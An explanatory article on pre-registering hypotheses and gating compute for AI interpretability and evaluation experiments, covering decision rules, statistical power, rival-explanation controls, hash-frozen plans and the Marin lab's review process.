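# Pre-registering and reviewing hypotheses before compute is spent on AI experiments

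## What it means to register a hypothesis and gate an experiment

Pre-registration means writing down, before an experiment has results, what it tests, how the researcher will run it, and which outcomes will count for and against the hypothesis. The practice comes from medicine and psychology. Some AI researchers have adopted it, and some of them also require an expensive run to pass a review before it starts.

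Suppose a researcher believes that one small component of a language model makes the model refuse harmful requests. She wants eight graphics processors (GPUs) for a week, or 1,344 GPU-hours, to remove that component from several models and count how often they still refuse. The colleague who controls the machines asks what result would show that she is wrong. She writes that her claim stands if removing the component cuts refusals by at least 30 percentage points and removing random components of the same size cuts them by less than 5. The claim fails if removing her chosen component cuts refusals by less than 10 points, and any other result is inconclusive. The colleague reads the plan, asks her to test more random components, and releases the machines.

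### A record and a gate

The researcher's note is a pre-registration. It records the hypothesis, the method and the rule for judging the outcome, and it is dated before the results exist, so later readers can compare the plan with the paper. The part with the numbers is the decision rule, which states which results count as support, as refutation and as inconclusive. The colleague's approval is a gate, a point at which an experiment may not start, continue or use more compute until a named person or system approves it.

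A threshold or prediction recorded after the researchers have seen results is not pre-registered, however precise it is. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how far small changes of wording sway language models that grade other models' answers, treats effects below 0.02 on its scale as too small to matter. Its authors chose that threshold after seeing the first results, so they describe it as declared and not pre-registered. Studies also differ in where they keep the record. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, kept its predictions in the project's own repository with a timestamp and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The plan is therefore frozen, meaning that later changes are visible, but an outsider has to trust the authors' own clock more than with a public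 registry. Deviations, which are differences between what the researchers registered and what they did, are acceptable if the final paper lists and explains them.

A study can register its hypotheses without having a working gate. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) describes a project in which an autonomous research agent tested whether ideas from physics could shrink language models. Each prediction went into a public repository before the pilot data existed. Lu also had a program designed to block any attempt to build or publish a paper whose registration was missing or late. In September 2026, Lu checked and found that nothing in the project loaded that program, and found no evidence that it had ever run. "The timestamp is a record, not a gate," Lu concludes. The registrations were still useful because three of four pilots failed under rules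 that Lu had fixed beforehand, and readers can verify that the rules came first.

One further study in Lu's programme did have a gate. It needed rented cloud computing, and under its plan, Lu could not submit it until two cheaper studies had jointly shown the predicted pattern in at least 80% of the attention heads they examined (attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information between positions in a text). The cheaper studies did not meet this condition, and Lu has deferred the expensive one.

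Gates without registration are probably more common, since any shared computing cluster rations its machines somehow. A manager who must approve every job above 500 GPU-hours may ask what it costs and whether the project looks promising, then approve it without anyone having recorded a prediction. The researcher is then free to decide afterwards what the run showed.

A registered report combines registration with gating. Under BMC Biology's *Registered Reports* guidelines, authors submit an introduction, methods and any pilot data for review before anyone knows the results. If the plan passes, the journal grants a provisional "in-principle acceptance". The authors then run the study, and the reviewers check whether they kept to the plan. The importance or conclusiveness of the findings does not affect the decision to publish. The journal controls only publication, so a laboratory can still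 run any experiment it likes, but for a registered report it must confirm that it collected all data other than pilot data after the acceptance.

Writers on AI do not always distinguish preregistration from peer review. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a paper on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, notes that it is ambiguous whether "preregistration" includes peer review, and then assumes that it does.

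The terms "confirmatory" and "exploratory" apply to single analyses as well as to whole studies. A confirmatory test is one whose hypothesis, analysis and decision rule the researcher fixed before seeing the data. Exploratory work looks for patterns and produces hypotheses without such a rule. One project usually contains both. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how software grades written explanations of single units ("neurons") in a language model, began with a pilot run on 40 neurons. A pilot run is a small run made to check the code, set thresholds or choose a design. The study then set down three possible outcomes in writing, ruled out later exclusions or changes of method, and ran the experiment on 400 neurons. The paper has a separate entry for what was not preregistered.

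### What the experiments measure

Most of the experiments at issue belong to interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, or to model evaluation, which measures what a model does. A model computes a long series of numbers, called activations, as it turns input into output. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read some property from those activations. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe to test whether a language model choosing a path through a symbolic maze also represents the path it does not take. Sion registered the criterion and opened the sealed test data once. The probe scored 2.0% on 293 pairs of cases, while a baseline that saw only the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%.

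If the probe had succeeded, Sion could have said that the information was recoverable from the activations, but not that the model used it. To test whether a model uses information, researchers intervene on its internal computation. An ablation removes or replaces part of that computation to see how the model's behaviour changes, as in the refusal example above. The prompts printed in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) require an AI agent to plan this kind of intervention and fill in a field for the expected result before any code exists.

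AI evaluations usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. When answers are open-ended, researchers often have a second language model, called the judge, grade them. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites evidence that such judges have systematic biases, are sensitive to the order in which answers appear, and change between versions. Vaccaro therefore wants the registration to also include the judge's version and instructions.

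### False findings

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions a researcher makes while collecting and analysing data. In AI experiments, these are the choices of data, prompt, model, metric and analysis that a researcher can vary until the result they want appears. They can do this without being dishonest, because each choice looks reasonable and people are good at finding reasons for the one that worked.

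The arithmetic is short. A statistical test with a 5% error rate gives a false positive in 5% of the cases where no effect exists, and correctly finds nothing in the other 95%. If a researcher makes 20 independent tries at a nonexistent effect, the chance that all 20 correctly find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

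1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. A researcher who reports only the successful try will present it as a 5% risk.

Real tries are rarely independent because they reuse the same data. This lowers the false-positive rate for a given number of tries, but the rate can still be very high. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples containing no effect and gave the imaginary researcher four common kinds of freedom. Choosing between two outcome measures raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group when the first test was not significant gave a rate of 7.7%, optional use of gender in the analysis gave 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three conditions gave 12.6%. All four together gave 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment with 20 students, which produced the false result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles made people nearly a year and a half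 younger, according to their dates of birth.

Hypothesising after the results are known (HARKing) means presenting a pattern found in the data as if it had been predicted. Lakens's textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* illustrates it with the psychologist Daryl Bem, who in 2011 published experiments supposedly showing that people can sense the future. In one experiment, participants guessed which of two curtains hid a picture, which could be any of five kinds. The main result was that they beat chance on erotic pictures, with a p-value of 0.013 (chance alone would give a result at least that strong about 13 times in 1,000). Correcting for five tests would have required a p-value below 0.01. Readers could not tell whether Bem had predicted an effect for erotic pictures alone.

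In interpretability research, a claim that fails in its strong form can survive in a weaker one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for fixing numerical thresholds before analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way and its author cannot quietly narrow it.

Selective reporting means leaving out attempts that did not work. Vaccaro gives the example of a paper that reports results from GPT-4 without mentioning that the researcher also tested Claude and Gemini. Psychologists have to recruit and pay people for every extra attempt, but an extra configuration of an AI experiment can take seconds and cost pennies. When Vaccaro ran a single question through 2,430 configurations, the answers ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

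### Runs that could not have settled their question

The other problem is waste, which is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A run is wasted when no possible result could have answered its question, so a failed experiment that gives a clear negative answer does not count as waste.

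Sometimes the sample is too small. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. The scores differed by 0.58 percentage points, which many papers would report as equivalence. But the two versions disagreed on 17.66% of the individual problems, and the small gap was what remained after the disagreements cancelled. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate versions differ by no more than 2 points, at the usual 5% error rate, an evaluation needs

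n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √0.1766 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,730 problems.

The first two numbers are standard constants for the error rate and the 80% chance. The disagreement rate is unknown before the run, but Singh's tables give a typical rate of 7.7% for this benchmark, and even that rate requires 1,184 problems. A reviewer with the table could have said before the run that 1,000 problems would probably not support a claim of equivalence.

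Safety tests allow a similar calculation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that gives no harmful answers to a set of 520 harmful prompts. If the model's true rate of harmful answers is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, this result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. Halving those odds would take nearly 1,400 prompts. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 138 prompts are enough, so the set of 520 is adequate for testing common harms but not rare ones.

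More data would not fix every design. In an exploratory follow-up, Sion found that a probe able to identify the path the model had chosen could also identify the unchosen one by elimination, so a high score would not have shown whether the model represented the alternative. Other questions can be answered without running the model. For example, one of Lu's compression ideas failed because of the arithmetic of a table of numbers stored in the model, which Lu could have inspected directly.

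Registration alone does not prevent any of this, but it requires the researcher to write down the sample size and the decision rule, and a gate gives someone a chance to check them before the money is spent.

### What test sets, released code and checklists leave open

The best-known safeguard against self-deception in machine learning is the held-out test set. Researchers fit models on one part of the data, choose among them on a second part and test the chosen model once on a third. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it doesn't stop researchers from changing the question. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares is close to 100% accurate, because few posts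 get that many. With the same data and model specification, predicting the number of shares explains about 35% of the variation. A researcher can try both and publish the first without misusing the test set. Hofman and colleagues propose registering twice, once before training and again before using the test data. Vaccaro notes that many experiments on AI behaviour have no test set to hold back, because the experiment is itself the evaluation.

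Released code lets others repeat a paper's analysis, but it may not include the analyses that the researchers tried and dropped. Singh found that changing only the filter that extracts final answers from the same model outputs raised the score on one benchmark from 23.2% to 56.6%. A paper could report either score, with code that reproduces it exactly, and leave out the other.

Authors use reproducibility checklists to report details such as settings and data splits. The EMNLP conference on language processing had authors fill one in for 2020. They complete these checklists when they submit a paper, after they know their results, so an accurate answer about which metric they used doesn't show whether they chose it before seeing those results.

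Registration also cannot replace the older safeguards. Although the predictions were on record before the data, Lu's first published analysis of attention patterns mistakenly counted filler at the end of short texts as text. On average, 84% of the positions were filler. Lu had reported that 15 of the 16 heads in question fitted one curve, but once Lu excluded the filler, 12 of the 16 fitted a different one.

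### From clinical trials to machine learning

The idea of pre-registration dates back to at least 1966, when the psychologist David Bakan, quoted by Lakens, wondered whether researchers should record their choice of test in a central registry, or post themselves a letter so that the postmark would prove when they made it. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration has promoted trial registries since 1997, at first mainly to help the public take part in trials, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors now requires a trial to be registered at or before the enrolment of the first patient to be considered for publication.

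Psychology followed after 2011, the year of both Bem's article and the paper by Simmons and colleagues, who mostly recommended disclosure. They wanted authors to list every measure and condition, but required them to set only the rule for ending data collection in advance. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated published psychology studies and found statistically significant results in 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. The period became known as the replication crisis, a name that Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) reject because they see the period as an improvement, like rain after a long drought. Registered reports date from 2013, and Vaccaro counts more than 100,000 public registrations on one platform, the Open Science Framework.

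*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg and colleagues, 2021) is the main proposal for preregistration in language processing. They searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned the practice. They drafted nine questions for experimenters to answer beforehand, including what the hypothesis is, what the parameter settings will be and why they chose the dataset. They wrote a separate list for studies of a system's errors. They also argued for registered reports, partly because reviewers might save energy by catching a flaw before an expensive run, but they knew of no journal in the field that offered them. They conceded that researchers cannot foresee everything when they write a plan, that a dishonest author can register a study after finishing it, and that a field with little theory may have few hypotheses worth testing this way.

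Machine learning researchers tried pre-registration in a small computer vision trial in 2019, then in workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, in 2020 and 2021. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, in *The pre-registration workshop*, define a pre-registered paper as one that goes to peer review without any experimental results, which is called a registered report here. According to the organisers' site, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors in 2021 submitted proposals of up to five pages in September, received decisions in October and had until the following spring to submit results.

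PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), the proceedings of the first workshop, contains 23 completed papers. The second workshop accepted ten proposals, but dblp's page for the *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* lists only three papers with results. It is unclear what happened to the other seven. Their authors may have published elsewhere or never run the experiments, since acceptance in advance did not oblige them to finish. dblp's index of the *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists no edition after 2021. The format reappeared in 2023 at an online conference on continual learning, the study of models that keep learning as new data arrive. The conference's *Call for Papers & Talks* (Smith, 2023) invited ideas and experimental protocols first and findings later.

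No AI research venue required pre-registration when *Reproducibility* appeared in October 2025. In a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Vaccaro asks conferences, journals and funders to make pre-registration standard for experiments with AI agents.

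## What a hypothesis must state to pass review

Registration forms and journal guidelines differ in detail, but six requirements cover most of what a reviewer must check before approving the use of compute. Some observation must be able to refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis must name the metric that will be used to judge it, with a predicted direction and a threshold. That threshold must be larger than the variation between repeated runs. Each rival explanation needs a control that distinguishes it from the hypothesis. The plan must specify what decision follows from each outcome, including an inconclusive one, and estimate how much compute the experiment will use.

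Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, used a form that covers most of this. Kanke gave AI agents recent papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments, 415 in all, each in the same format:

| Field | What the proposer enters |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The one claim that the experiment tests |
| Closest work | Earlier papers, and how the experiment differs from each |
| Inputs and method | Data, code, models and steps, in enough detail for an engineer who has only this form |
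| Registered event | One number, a relation (greater, less or within an interval) and a threshold |
| Evaluation | How to compute the number, how many repetitions to run, and which controls to use or why none are needed |
| Resources | The models to run and the expected minutes |
| Full-scale study | The larger experiment that a success would justify |

Each experiment was then built by a separate AI agent, sometimes a fresh copy of the model that proposed it. This agent couldn't see the proposer's reasoning, so the entries on the form had to be complete. The form has no field for rival explanations, and it includes a next step only for a success.

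The rest of this section uses an invented example. A researcher wants to register the claim that "the model stores truth along one direction in layer 20". Her model has 32 layers, or stages of processing, and its activation at each position in a text is a list of 4,096 numbers. A direction is another list of 4,096 numbers, scaled to length 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the reading along that direction. She expects high readings for true statements and low ones for false statements. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of baselines for probes, Marks and Tegmark reported such directions in 2023 and found that they carried over to new sets of statements.

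### A claim that could turn out false

As worded, her claim is almost impossible to refute. If she looks for a direction that separates true from false statements in a set of 2,000, she will find one whether or not the model represents truth. A single direction can almost always split 2,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, even if the labels are random coin tosses.

She can repair this by fitting the direction on one set of statements and testing it on another. The hypothesis then reads, "A direction fitted on 2,000 statements about cities and animals will separate true from false in 2,000 statements about chemistry and sport." The two sets must not share facts. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which tests whether models represent which of two things causes the other, pairs each question with its reverse and keeps both in the same set. As a control, it also fits a probe on shuffled labels.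 If that probe still scores well, there is a leak in the data.

The word "stores" also needs clarifying, because it could mean that an outsider can read truth from the activations or that the model itself uses that information. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) separates the two in a model called Minerva-7B. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. On 25 prompts where the model suppressed the correct answer, removing the probe's direction from the activations never restored that answer, whereas removing a direction tied to the false answer restored it on 11. If the researcher means that the model uses the direction, she should write that it "relies on" the direction when it judges statements, and test that.

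A reviewer will probably ask her to drop the word "one." In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) extracted from Llama-3.3-70B several directions at right angles to each other, so that none repeated the information in another. Each of the first five separated true from false well across several kinds of truth. The researchers also found that pushing activations along a general truth direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. These results may not carry over to her smaller model, but she has no reason to make the experiment depend on there being only one direction. Her claim becomes "The model relies on a direction in layer 20, fitted as described, when it judges whether statements are true."

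### A number, a direction and a threshold

A hypothesis must also state whether the result should get better or worse, and by how much. "Removing the direction will substantially affect the model's judgements" states neither, because any change could count as substantial and "affect" could mean improvement or decline.

A hypothesis must state the sign of the effect it predicts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage in training at which small models do worse than chance. The researchers could read from a direction in the activations whether a name had appeared before, and they subtracted that direction to test whether it caused the bad predictions. If it had, performance should have recovered. Instead, performance got steadily worse, while subtracting control directions left it roughly unchanged. Under a registration that predicted only "an effect larger than the controls",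 this result would have counted as a success.

The threshold also has to be strict enough for the claim. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses AUROC to measure how well truth directions transfer between plain and negated statements. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfect reversal. The paper counts anything above 0.5 as successful generalisation. That threshold is reasonable for testing whether any information transfers, but a score of 0.52 would pass and still be useless for detecting false statements.

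Our researcher therefore writes: "Removing the direction will lower the model's accuracy on the test set by at least 20 percentage points." Her model judges about 91% of statements correctly and would get 50% by guessing, so 20 points is about half of what it could lose. She also specifies that she will score answers by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the words "true" and "false", which yields an answer for every statement. If she instead used a program that looks for those words in the model's output, and removal made the model ramble, the program would count the rambling as errors and accuracy would fall for a reason unrelated to truth.

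Any threshold is partly arbitrary. In Kanke's study, four proposals tested nearly the same idea about why a certain kind of language model makes errors, and all three AI reviewers read all four results as support. Yet only the three proposals with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, while the fourth, with a threshold of 8, failed. A plan should therefore give the reason for its threshold, and the paper should report the size of the effect along with the verdict.

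### Rival explanations and their controls

The 20-point prediction could fail and has a clear threshold, but it cannot distinguish the researcher's explanation from some of its rivals. Suppose the direction tracks only whether the names in a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. A model that lost this information would also misjudge statements about Paris. If the 20-point fall is 90% likely under both explanations, observing it multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds don't change. To tell the explanations apart, the researcher needs to test a case where they predict different results.

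Negated statements can distinguish a truth direction from an association direction. "Paris is not in France" is false, but its names belong together, so a truth direction should give it a low reading and an association direction a high one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this comparison for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted on plain statements were nearly perfect on other plain statements. On negated statements, however, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 because they scored false statements higher than true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who had chosen layer 7 and tested only plain statements would have wrongly reported an excellent truth direction. Layer 20 is a safer choice, but a different model could behave differently, so the registration requires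 an AUROC of at least 0.80 on negated statements.

Familiarity is another rival explanation, since true statements tend to contain combinations of names that are common in the model's training data. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) shows that models can have a familiarity direction that affects their behavior. Pushing Gemma-4-12B towards "unfamiliar" made it refuse every question about well-known athletes, and pushing it the other way ended its refusals about unknown and invented ones. To separate familiarity from truth, the researcher adds 200 obscure truths and 200 familiar falsehoods, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". If the proposed truth direction tracks familiarity instead, the falsehoods will get higher readings and the AUROC on these statements will be below 0.5.

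The wording of the statements might also reveal the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* tests this with a classifier that is given only short runs of words, not the model's activations. The classifier scored 0.49 when it was fitted on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, while the published truth probes scored 0.97, so wording could not explain the probes' success. The test needs no language model, so our researcher can run it before the review and replace any statements whose wording reveals the answer.

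The last rival is plain damage. Disturbing layer 20 in any way might make the model worse at everything. To remove the direction, she changes each activation h to

h′ = h − (h·v − m) v,

where v is the direction, h·v is the reading and m is the average reading in the fitting set. Afterwards, every statement has the same reading, m. The obvious control is to do the same with a random direction, but this is too gentle. A random direction holds on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fair control moves the activation just as far as the real removal did, in a random direction r:

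h′ = h − (h·v − m) r.

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) includes a control of this kind for a direction that makes models add or drop a negation. In the typical run, random directions of equal length never added a negation but dropped one in up to 8% of cases. Because random shifts can have some effect, the registration needs a limit for them too. Our researcher requires the worst of 20 random shifts to cause a fall of less than 5 points. She also requires that removing the truth direction lower the score by less than 3 points on an unrelated task, picking the grammatical sentence from each of 1,000 pairs.

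Evaluations need controls for rival explanations just as much. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) used a program to search for better prompts for a 14-billion-parameter model that answered questions about ageing and survival. Accuracy rose from 20% to 54%, so a predicted gain of at least 20 points would have passed easily. But a rule that ignored each question's details and always gave the most common answer also scored 54%. On questions about whether a person survived ten years, the best prompts led the model to answer "yes" at least 94% of the time. In their next study, Xu and Chen registered a comparison with the constant answer as a separate hypothesis.

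### A threshold larger than the noise

A precisely predicted effect can still be smaller than the variation between runs. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) tested whether an AI agent repaired faults better when it could look up records of past incidents. The faults were in Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many computers, and each repair was scored from 0 to 1. For one type of fault, the records appeared to raise the score by 0.17 with three runs per condition. The estimate was 0.09 with 20 runs and −0.03 with 40. For another fault, an apparent gain of 0.41 shrank to 0.003.

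The scores of single runs had a standard deviation of up to about 0.16. If each condition has n runs with standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

s × √(2/n).

With s = 0.16, the standard error of the difference is 0.13 for 3 runs per condition, 0.05 for 20 and 0.04 for 40. Chance is an unlikely explanation only when a difference is at least roughly twice its standard error. The hypothesis "The records will raise the score by 0.05, with three runs per condition" therefore fails review, because noise alone would often produce a difference of that size.

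Raising the threshold to 0.10 and running 20 repetitions removes most false alarms, but a real effect of exactly 0.10 would then clear the bar only about half the time. BMC Biology requires registered reports that use standard significance tests to have at least a 90% chance of detecting the effect they predict, and wants authors to base the calculation on the smallest available or meaningful estimate of that effect, since published estimates tend to be too large. For an effect of 0.10, this takes

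n = 2 × (3.24 × 0.16 / 0.10)² ≈ 54 runs per condition,

where 3.24 combines the constants for a 5% error rate and a 90% chance of detection. The repaired version reads: "The records will raise the average score by an amount distinguishable from zero, in 54 runs per condition, which is enough to detect a gain of 0.10."

In the truth example, the model stays fixed and the random seed determines which statements go into each fit. The researcher divides her fitting set into five groups of 400, fits a direction on each and averages the five results. She discloses a pilot run on a smaller model, in which the fall in accuracy varied between fits with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, far less than the 20-point fall she requires. The larger model could be noisier, so she registers that the result will count as inconclusive if its standard deviation exceeds 5 points.

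### A decision for every outcome

"If the agent improves, we will expand the incident records" leaves the researcher free to expand them anyway after a disappointing result. Odmark and colleagues wrote a decision matrix before any of the runs in their main experiment, which covered three types of fault:

| Outcome | Decision |
|---|---|
| Significant improvement on 2 of 3 faults | Continue as planned and treat the records as a proven source of improvement |
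| Mixed: significant on 1 of 3, the rest positive but not significant | Release a limited version and postpone larger investment |
| Overall effect null or negative | Move investment away from looking up past incidents |

This is much better than deciding afterwards, but the result did not fit the matrix. One fault showed a significant gain of 0.058, another a non-significant gain of 0.091, and the third a loss of 0.032. Odmark and colleagues classed this as "mixed", although that row requires the other two faults to lean positive. The overall gain of 0.039 was not significant either, so a stricter reader could have called the result null and chosen the bottom row, which leads to a different decision. Odmark and colleagues had ruled out changing the matrix after seeing the data, but they still had to judge which row applied.

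A reviewer can catch this by inventing results and checking that each falls in exactly one row. Rules based on a confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, pass this check easily. Xu and Chen used such a rule to test whether a simple setting was meaningfully worse than a more elaborate one, with a margin of 5 points. The claim "not meaningfully worse" holds if the whole interval lies above −5, fails if the whole interval lies below −5, and is inconclusive otherwise. A similar rule for the Kubernetes study might be to continue if the whole interval lies above 0.05, stop if the whole interval lies below 0.05, and otherwise double the number of runs once before deciding. The interval for the overall result was roughly −0.02 to 0.10, so the result would have been inconclusive and the rule would have required more runs.

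Inconclusive results need the most thought because researchers are tempted to repeat the experiment endlessly. After Kanke's experiments had run, AI reviewers recommended a next step for each. If a run had not answered its question, they could recommend repairing a named fault, stopping because a premise of the question had proved false, or making no decision, but they could not recommend a larger study. BMC Biology lets authors who plan to collect data until the evidence is strong enough set a maximum sample, but it must be large enough that even an inconclusive result would be an important message for the field.

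Some inconclusive results can be avoided with "outcome-neutral" checks, which BMC Biology also asks for. These checks show that the experiment could have detected an effect, and they don't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. If our researcher's model initially judged only 55% of statements correctly, its accuracy could not fall by 20 points without going well below chance, and a small fall would be uninformative. She therefore requires a starting accuracy of at least 85%. She also checks that the removed direction no longer separates true statements from false ones, to catch mistakes in the code.

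### An estimate of cost

A compute estimate should show the counts behind it so that a reviewer can question each figure separately. "We need the cluster for about a week" gives the reviewer nothing to check. The researcher has 2,000 test statements, 400 familiarity statements and 1,000 sentence pairs, which make 4,400 short texts. She runs them through 26 versions of the model: the original, five with a fitted direction removed and 20 with random shifts. That makes 114,400 texts to process, which takes about 38 minutes on one GPU at 50 texts per second.

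The estimate should also include the run that a success would lead to, which here is a 400 GPU-hour study of every layer in three larger models. The reviewer can then see that the test uses less than one GPU-hour to help decide whether to use 400, and can refuse the larger study without blocking the test.

A cost estimate can also help protect an experiment from interruption. In October 2026, Xu and Chen's account with a computing provider ran out of money during their second study, and the provider shut down their machine. They moved to another GPU, repeated 900 requests for each model to check that the outputs matched, and reran the interrupted evaluation from scratch. For their fourth study, they set a spending limit of 700 yuan and logged an estimated 291.

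### The finished registration and three possible results

The table gives the researcher's conditions for support, followed by three invented sets of results.

| Measure | Required for support | Pass | Failure | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | at least 85% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Fall after removing the direction | at least 20 points | 27 | 4 | 24 |
| Largest fall from a random shift | under 5 points | 3 | 2 | 14 |
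| Fall on the grammar task | under 3 points | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| AUROC on negated statements | at least 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| AUROC on the familiarity test | at least 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The registration also fixes the order in which she applies the rules. If the starting accuracy, the random shifts, the grammar task or the spread between fits misses its limit, the result is inconclusive regardless of the other numbers. If those checks pass, the claim fails when accuracy falls by less than 10 points or when either AUROC is below 0.60. It passes when every condition in the table holds. Any other result is inconclusive.

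If the run passes, she may apply for the 400 GPU-hours. In the failed run, the direction distinguishes true from false statements very well, but the model barely relies on it. She publishes that result and drops the larger study. The failure does not show that the model does not use information about truth, since it may rely on other directions like those that Ying and colleagues found. Testing that would require a new registration.

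Accuracy fell by 24 points in the inconclusive run, which would have looked like a success without the controls. A random shift of the same size lowered accuracy by up to 14 points, and grammar also got worse, so some of the fall came from general damage. The plan allows one repair, limited to one more GPU-hour, in which she changes activations only at the last word of each statement. She stops if the second run is also inconclusive.

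### Freezing the plan

Readers need a way to check whether the plan changed after the reviewer approved it. A public registry such as the Open Science Framework keeps a dated copy on a server that the researcher does not control. The registry can keep the plan private for a set period, so registration need not reveal the idea early.

Many AI researchers already use Git, a version-control system that records successive states of a project's files. A Git tag is a permanent-looking name for one of those states, such as "plan-v1". Researchers can also compute a hash, or fingerprint, of the plan using the standard SHA-256 method.

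Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, combined these tools. The study tested whether models could work out the rules of worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as one where force produces speed instead of acceleration. For each world, Zhang put the predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts into one file before generating any study data. The criteria included a numerical range for each quantitative prediction a model had to make. Zhang wrote the file's hash into its header and tagged that version of the project. A program recomputes the hash whenever anyone commits a change, and rejects the change if the hashes differ.

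This reliably catches accidental and careless edits. The program would miss a deliberate change to both the file and the hash in its header, though the project's history would show the edit. The owner of a repository can also rewrite its history, move a tag and set a false date, so outsiders get firm evidence of timing only if someone else held a copy at the time. Xu and Chen froze their first three plans in a private repository and later published the files with their hashes. They acknowledge that a reader can confirm that these are the files they froze, but not when they froze them. They registered the fourth plan on the Open Science Framework at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026 and froze it in their own repository four minutes later.

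Plans sometimes contain mistakes, and researchers don't have to run a broken experiment because they froze the plan. When Zhang finds a flaw in a criterion after running experiments, the rule is to create a new version with its own tag and hash, and to flag the change in any results published under it. The original stays in place and still governs the experiments that ran under it. Xu and Chen attach dated addenda, which give the reason for each change and what they had already seen of the results. The second detail matters because a correction is much less suspicious if it was made before anyone had seen an accuracy figure. For registered reports, BMC Biology requires authors to consult the editors before they finish collecting data. Editors may allow a minor change, but for a substantial one the authors must withdraw the paper and submit a new plan.

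Xu and Chen's fourth study shows how much a small lapse can matter under a strict rule. Their plan required them to record hashes of the exact text of every request before the first call on the data reserved for replication. The software saved each request just before sending it, but nobody recorded the full list in advance. They disclosed this at the time as a harmless difference. After they had read the results, a review by Codex, an AI coding tool, found that their own rules classed it as a deviation, and that any deviation made all the study's claims descriptive only. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but five of the 12 claims were no longer labeled as having met their criteria.

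Their decision was honest, but under the rule a missing list counted the same as a changed threshold. A plan can avoid this by stating in advance how serious each kind of deviation is. For example, our researcher's registration might let her remove an outdated test statement if she records the removal before computing any accuracy. Changing the 20-point threshold or replacing the random shifts would make the affected result exploratory.

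## How a review gate works, from proposal to launch

A frozen plan records what a researcher intended, but someone still has to decide whether the run may start. Marin, an open lab for language models, and LoopTitan, a research project from November 2026, have published how they decide this. Both train models, so their runs are longer and more expensive than most interpretability experiments and evaluations.

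### From issue to launch at Marin

Marin develops its models in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Anyone who wants to run an experiment first opens an issue, a numbered page with a description and comments. Marin's guidelines require the description to state the change, the scale and the metrics. For example, an experiment might try three optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training) on models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28 billion tokens (word fragments). The description must also include a "hypothesis or goal", which Marin defines as a prediction made in advance and treats as a preregistration. One named person is responsible for the issue.

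The researcher then writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that others can read before it joins the shared project. The pull request comes with a sanity check, a version of the experiment small enough to run on a local GPU, and a dry run, which goes through the steps of the full experiment without doing the expensive work. The dry run shows reviewers what the experiment would launch and roughly what it would cost. They judge the code and the sanity check's output. If they approve, the researcher runs the full experiment and posts the results on the issue that holds the prediction.

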